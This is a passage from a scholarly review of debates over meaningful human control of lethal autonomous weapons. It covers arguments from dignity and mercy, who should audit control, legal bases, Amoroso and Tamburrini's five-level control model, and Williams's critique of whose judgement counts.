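The obvious difficulty with this objection is that it also applies to much of modern war. An artillery shell understands nothing, and the crew that fires it at a set of coordinates may never see the people it kills. Shany and Shereshevsky add that if programmers and commanders restrict a weapon to lawful targets, it is unclear how their decision differs morally from a soldier's. Susanne Burri compares the weapon to a lion, which shows no disrespect to its prey. Her comparison answers the complaint that machines disrespect the people they kill, but Sparrow also objects to people who send a machine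 to make the decision for them.

Dignity can even count in favour of autonomous weapons. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* asks whether a precise weapon that kills at once might be preferable to an imprecise one that leaves people to die slowly. According to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, a weapon meets the basic standard of respect if and only if it acts as a responsible combatant would. On that account, dignity depends on how the weapon performs, which testers could at least try to measure.

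Shany and Shereshevsky offer a version that avoids some of these problems. They recall George Orwell's account of the Spanish Civil War, in which he chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was running half-dressed and holding up his trousers. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but never require them, so a soldier can hold fire out of pity or for no clear reason. A weapon that attacks everything matching its target profile removes that possibility.

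Shany and Shereshevsky base their argument on the freedom to choose, not on human kindness. This matters because Kevin Jon Heller, another critic of the dignity argument, points out that soldiers also act cruelly and kill civilians on purpose. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a dramatic reduction in suffering might outweigh the value of choice, though they do not say how large it would have to be. They also accept that a weapon that imitated human restraint would weaken their case, but they see few signs that states plan to build one. *Bez prawa do litości* (2020), a Polish review of the dignity arguments, similarly concludes that only the argument from the absence of mercy is both valid and distinct from other objections, and that even this argument does not justify a global ban.

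Mercy also affects how many people die. If soldiers would have spared 10 of 100 lawful targets, a weapon that attacks all 100 lawfully kills ten more people. The count of unlawful deaths would still be zero. Testing can't settle whether those ten deaths should count against the weapon, because that is a question of value.

The argument from mercy is strongest when a weapon replaces a soldier who would have seen the person being attacked. It has little force against a weapon that shoots down missiles, because there is no one to show mercy to. It is therefore a much better argument for the ICRC's proposed ban on target profiles that represent people than for a ban on all autonomous weapons. Perišić (2025) finds that opponents of a complete ban do not necessarily believe that the weapons respect human dignity, and often have other reasons to prefer a different solution.

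### Who should judge whether control is adequate?

Wood (2026) argues that a commander can control a weapon by setting its limits before launch, even if nobody can supervise it afterwards. He assumes that states and companies act in good faith, meaning they at least try to follow the law and review their weapons properly. He thinks there would be little point in discussing rules without that assumption.

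If he is right, builders and commanders are the natural judges of their own control of the weapon. They have the secret test data, they know the mission, and their own troops suffer if the weapon fails. An outsider may not understand the system and might reveal weaknesses an enemy could exploit.

But assuming good faith does not account for honest mistakes. Nobody in the Patriot programme wanted to shoot down a friendly aircraft, yet what its testers knew never reached the crews. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that the US directive on autonomous weapons lets senior officials override its policy. The same weapon could fail a legal review today and pass next year because the policy has changed.

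Only a commander can judge, before a mission, whether a particular valley is quiet enough, but an outsider can later check what error rate the commander relied on, what the weapon did if an operator failed to answer, and whether anyone kept the records. Secrecy is a good reason to keep a rival's inspectors away from targeting software, but it doesn't rule out these checks, because a national auditor with a security clearance could do them.

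This disagreement probably matters most in practice, because the factual part of the argument about results depends on it. If only the military knows how often its autonomous weapons hit civilians, nobody else can tell whether they do so less often than human crews.

### How exact should the standard be?

Some people want an exact standard because a tester cannot fail a weapon for being insufficiently "meaningful", and because they worry that a vague standard lets every government approve its existing practice. Amoroso and Tamburrini, however, credit the phrase "meaningful human control" with a "constructive ambiguity" that helps states with different positions keep talking. The phrase also let diplomats move from defining autonomy, which had proved very hard, to asking how much control people should have.

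Defenders of an open standard are right that no single numerical limit would work for every attack. A required thirty-second wait, for example, would disable a ship's missile defences and still be far too short for a planned strike.

*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* tries to be more specific without using numbers by connecting five aspects of control. Awareness of the weapon and its surroundings guides the choice of weapon and the limits on where forces use it. Awareness and those limits make the effects predictable, and these four aspects together make it possible to hold someone accountable. An auditor could use the list to find the step that went wrong, but would still have to decide how much awareness or predictability is enough.

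A treaty could leave the general standard open and require each state to record its own figures before fielding a weapon, including the shortest time an operator will have to intervene. Diplomats would then not need to agree on the figures. A careless state could choose lax ones, but it would have to defend them, which is harder than defending a vague term such as "meaningful".

Part of this disagreement is only about words. Trabucco argues that governments' preferences for different terms, such as "appropriate human judgment" in US policy, have caused a stalemate over putting control into practice. Wood points out that changing the wording to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in the UN talks did not mean rejecting the idea behind the older phrase.

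Definitions can also make two positions look further apart than they are. Shany and Shereshevsky define meaningful human control as a person's ability to intervene at some point while a weapon engages its target, so a weapon that nobody can recall lacks it by definition. Wood calls definitions that require live oversight "bans in disguise". He compares such a weapon to a smart thermostat that he can adjust only in the morning. If it chills the room when a colleague with a medical condition visits, Wood argues, he has been forgetful but was still in control.

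Both sides could agree on what a weapon that cannot be recalled does and who set its limits, yet still disagree on whether to call this control. The disagreement that matters is over whether anyone may use such a weapon, and where. The thermostat comparison is less helpful here, because a thermostat regulates the one quantity its owner chose, while a weapon may meet people its commander did not know were there.

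### A new requirement, or a means of obeying the law?

Trabucco holds that the law of armed conflict does not explicitly require human control. It requires weapons and methods of war to meet existing obligations, and she sees little to suggest that control is a further duty once a weapon passes its legal review. Of the elements of control that the NGO Article 36 proposed in 2013, she argues that information about the target and its surroundings adds nothing new, because attackers already have to gather it. She considers accountability important but separate from control, since it comes after the attack and does not change how the weapon behaves. Governance writers would reply that accountability changes how people behave before the attack.

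Shany and Shereshevsky also find no explicit rule requiring human control, and accept that it is hard to call autonomous weapons unlawful today. But they suggest two ways lawyers might derive such a requirement from existing law.

The first relies on the Martens clause, a provision more than a century old that refers to "the laws of humanity" and "the dictates of the public conscience" and may fill gaps in the treaties. The clause's effect is disputed, and a precedent gives reason for caution. In 2009 the ICRC published guidance arguing from general principles that forces should use the least harmful means even against lawful targets, but important states and commentators largely rejected it.

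The other way is through human rights law. In battle, humanitarian law normally takes priority over human rights law because it is more specialised. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that human rights law could take priority on concerns that the drafters of humanitarian law did not anticipate, such as machines that select human targets. States that wanted the UN text to mention only humanitarian law would probably resist this.

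Trabucco's position is stronger as a description of current law. What the law should become is a question of value, and the answer depends on why control matters. Someone who cares only about results needs no separate rule requiring human control once a weapon reliably obeys the existing rules, but someone who thinks a person must always be free to hold fire does. They would disagree about a weapon that obeyed the law perfectly without supervision. If a weapon still makes serious mistakes, though, both have reason to demand many of the same limits, tests and ways to stop it.

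### Amoroso and Tamburrini's compromise

Amoroso and Tamburrini give humans three roles in an attempt to satisfy several sides. The fail-safe role should appeal to people who care about results, the "accountability attractor" role to those who want someone to answer in court, and the moral-agent role to defenders of the dignity argument.

They then match the level of control to the weapon's task, its surroundings and how it works. They adapted their five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

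| Level | What the human does | When the model allows it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Chooses among targets that software suggests | By default |
| 3 | Approves or rejects a target that software has selected | By exception, for targets planned in advance, or for people and crewed vehicles in places without civilians, such as the high seas |
| 4 | Supervises, and can override the weapon | By exception, for purely defensive use against objects |
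| 5 | Sets the mission and has no further part | Not allowed, unless the area and time are so narrow that each targeting decision is traceable to a person |

Under this model, states would have to agree on every exception. Loitering, learning and swarming all count as reasons for more human control because they make a weapon harder to predict. The model also offers a way to resolve the dispute about precision, since it leaves the general requirement open but sets a fairly exact rule for each use.

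Requiring only level 4 is sensible for a ship's gun that shoots down missiles over open sea, because the gun defends against objects in a simple setting. The human may do little as a fail-safe, since the engagement lasts seconds, but a mistake would put few people at risk.

The use of Patriot in Iraq is a harder test. Its crews were defending against missiles, but the airspace was so crowded with friendly aircraft that the setting was arguably too complicated for level 4. Yet more human control might not have saved the British Tornado, because a poorly informed crew did decide to fire at it. Amoroso and Tamburrini also call for understandable displays and training on a weapon's limits, and the Patriot case suggests that these matter more than the level of control.

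The Harpy NG can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours. In that time a vehicle travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could cover 540 kilometres, so a commander's knowledge of who is in the area will be badly out of date by the end. An enemy could also move a mobile radar next to a school or hospital. The model therefore requires level 1 or 2, with a person choosing each radar. This needs a working communications link, and the weapon would no longer be autonomous in the GGE's sense. Wood might call this a disguised ban, although Amoroso and Tamburrini are open about it.

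A ten-minute search over empty sea might qualify for the narrow exception to the ban on level 5, but the model does not specify limits on area or duration. Amoroso and Tamburrini would not exempt the British Brimstone missile, which they regard as a borderline case because in one mode it searches for targets inside a box that an operator has drawn. They point out that an earlier version, which worked only in this mode, did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modified missile that would let a person select the target with a laser. At least one military therefore found human selection necessary for a war among civilians, even though no treaty required it.

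The compromise has two weaknesses. It requires a human moral agent even if a weapon would kill fewer people without one, so it takes a side in the dispute about results. It also requires consensus for each exception. A veto in the CCW blocks new restrictions, but under the compromise a single state could use one to deny an exemption to a rival's missile defences. Governments that rely on such defences would be unlikely to sign unless the treaty already contained the exemptions they needed.

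### Whose judgement counts as human?

John Williams (2021), in *Locating LAWS*, argues that nearly everyone in this debate, whether they support or oppose the weapons, shares a narrow idea of the human in control as rational, detached and expert. He traces this ideal to Western philosophy and military experience and describes it as white and male. The people most likely to live where militaries use the weapons have almost no say in what control should mean.

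Williams reviewed research in security studies, law, ethics and engineering, and found no interest in what people who have lived under armed drones think about human control. Researchers had not asked them which tasks they would let an autonomous weapon do, or what they would give up for more human control. He criticises research by Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum for drawing on Western ethical theories and military experts, but notes that they recognised the need to study other perspectives. Verdiesen's later panel had a similar gap because she recruited its members for their knowledge of autonomous systems.

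Williams proposes research led by affected communities, a more honest history of how Western states have used force, and an end to assumptions of Western technological superiority. He also wants to draw on other philosophical traditions, such as Daoist, Confucian and Andean thought, in which a person exists through relationships with others. This idea fits poorly with a search for the one individual who controlled a weapon. Williams does not claim that the debate is a form of neocolonialism, and he does not want to discard the existing work.

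Williams's evidence about who gets asked is persuasive. It is less clear that different ways of thinking would produce a different standard, and he says this needs fieldwork. Many non-Western governments take part in the UN talks, but Williams replies that they argue within the same legal framework. That may be true, but it makes his thesis hard to test, because any government that appeals to humanitarian law then counts as evidence for the thesis. Events also complicate his expectation that these weapons would mainly affect poor, non-white populations. For example, the autonomous drones that reportedly struck a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in 2024 killed combatants.

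The critique is still relevant to who should judge whether control is adequate. A national auditor is independent of the military but usually answers to the country that fired the weapon. The families of the six people in Trabucco's scenario might care about the drone's error rate, whether the operator could have stopped the strike, or mostly whether anyone would explain it to them. Researchers would have to ask people in that position to find out.
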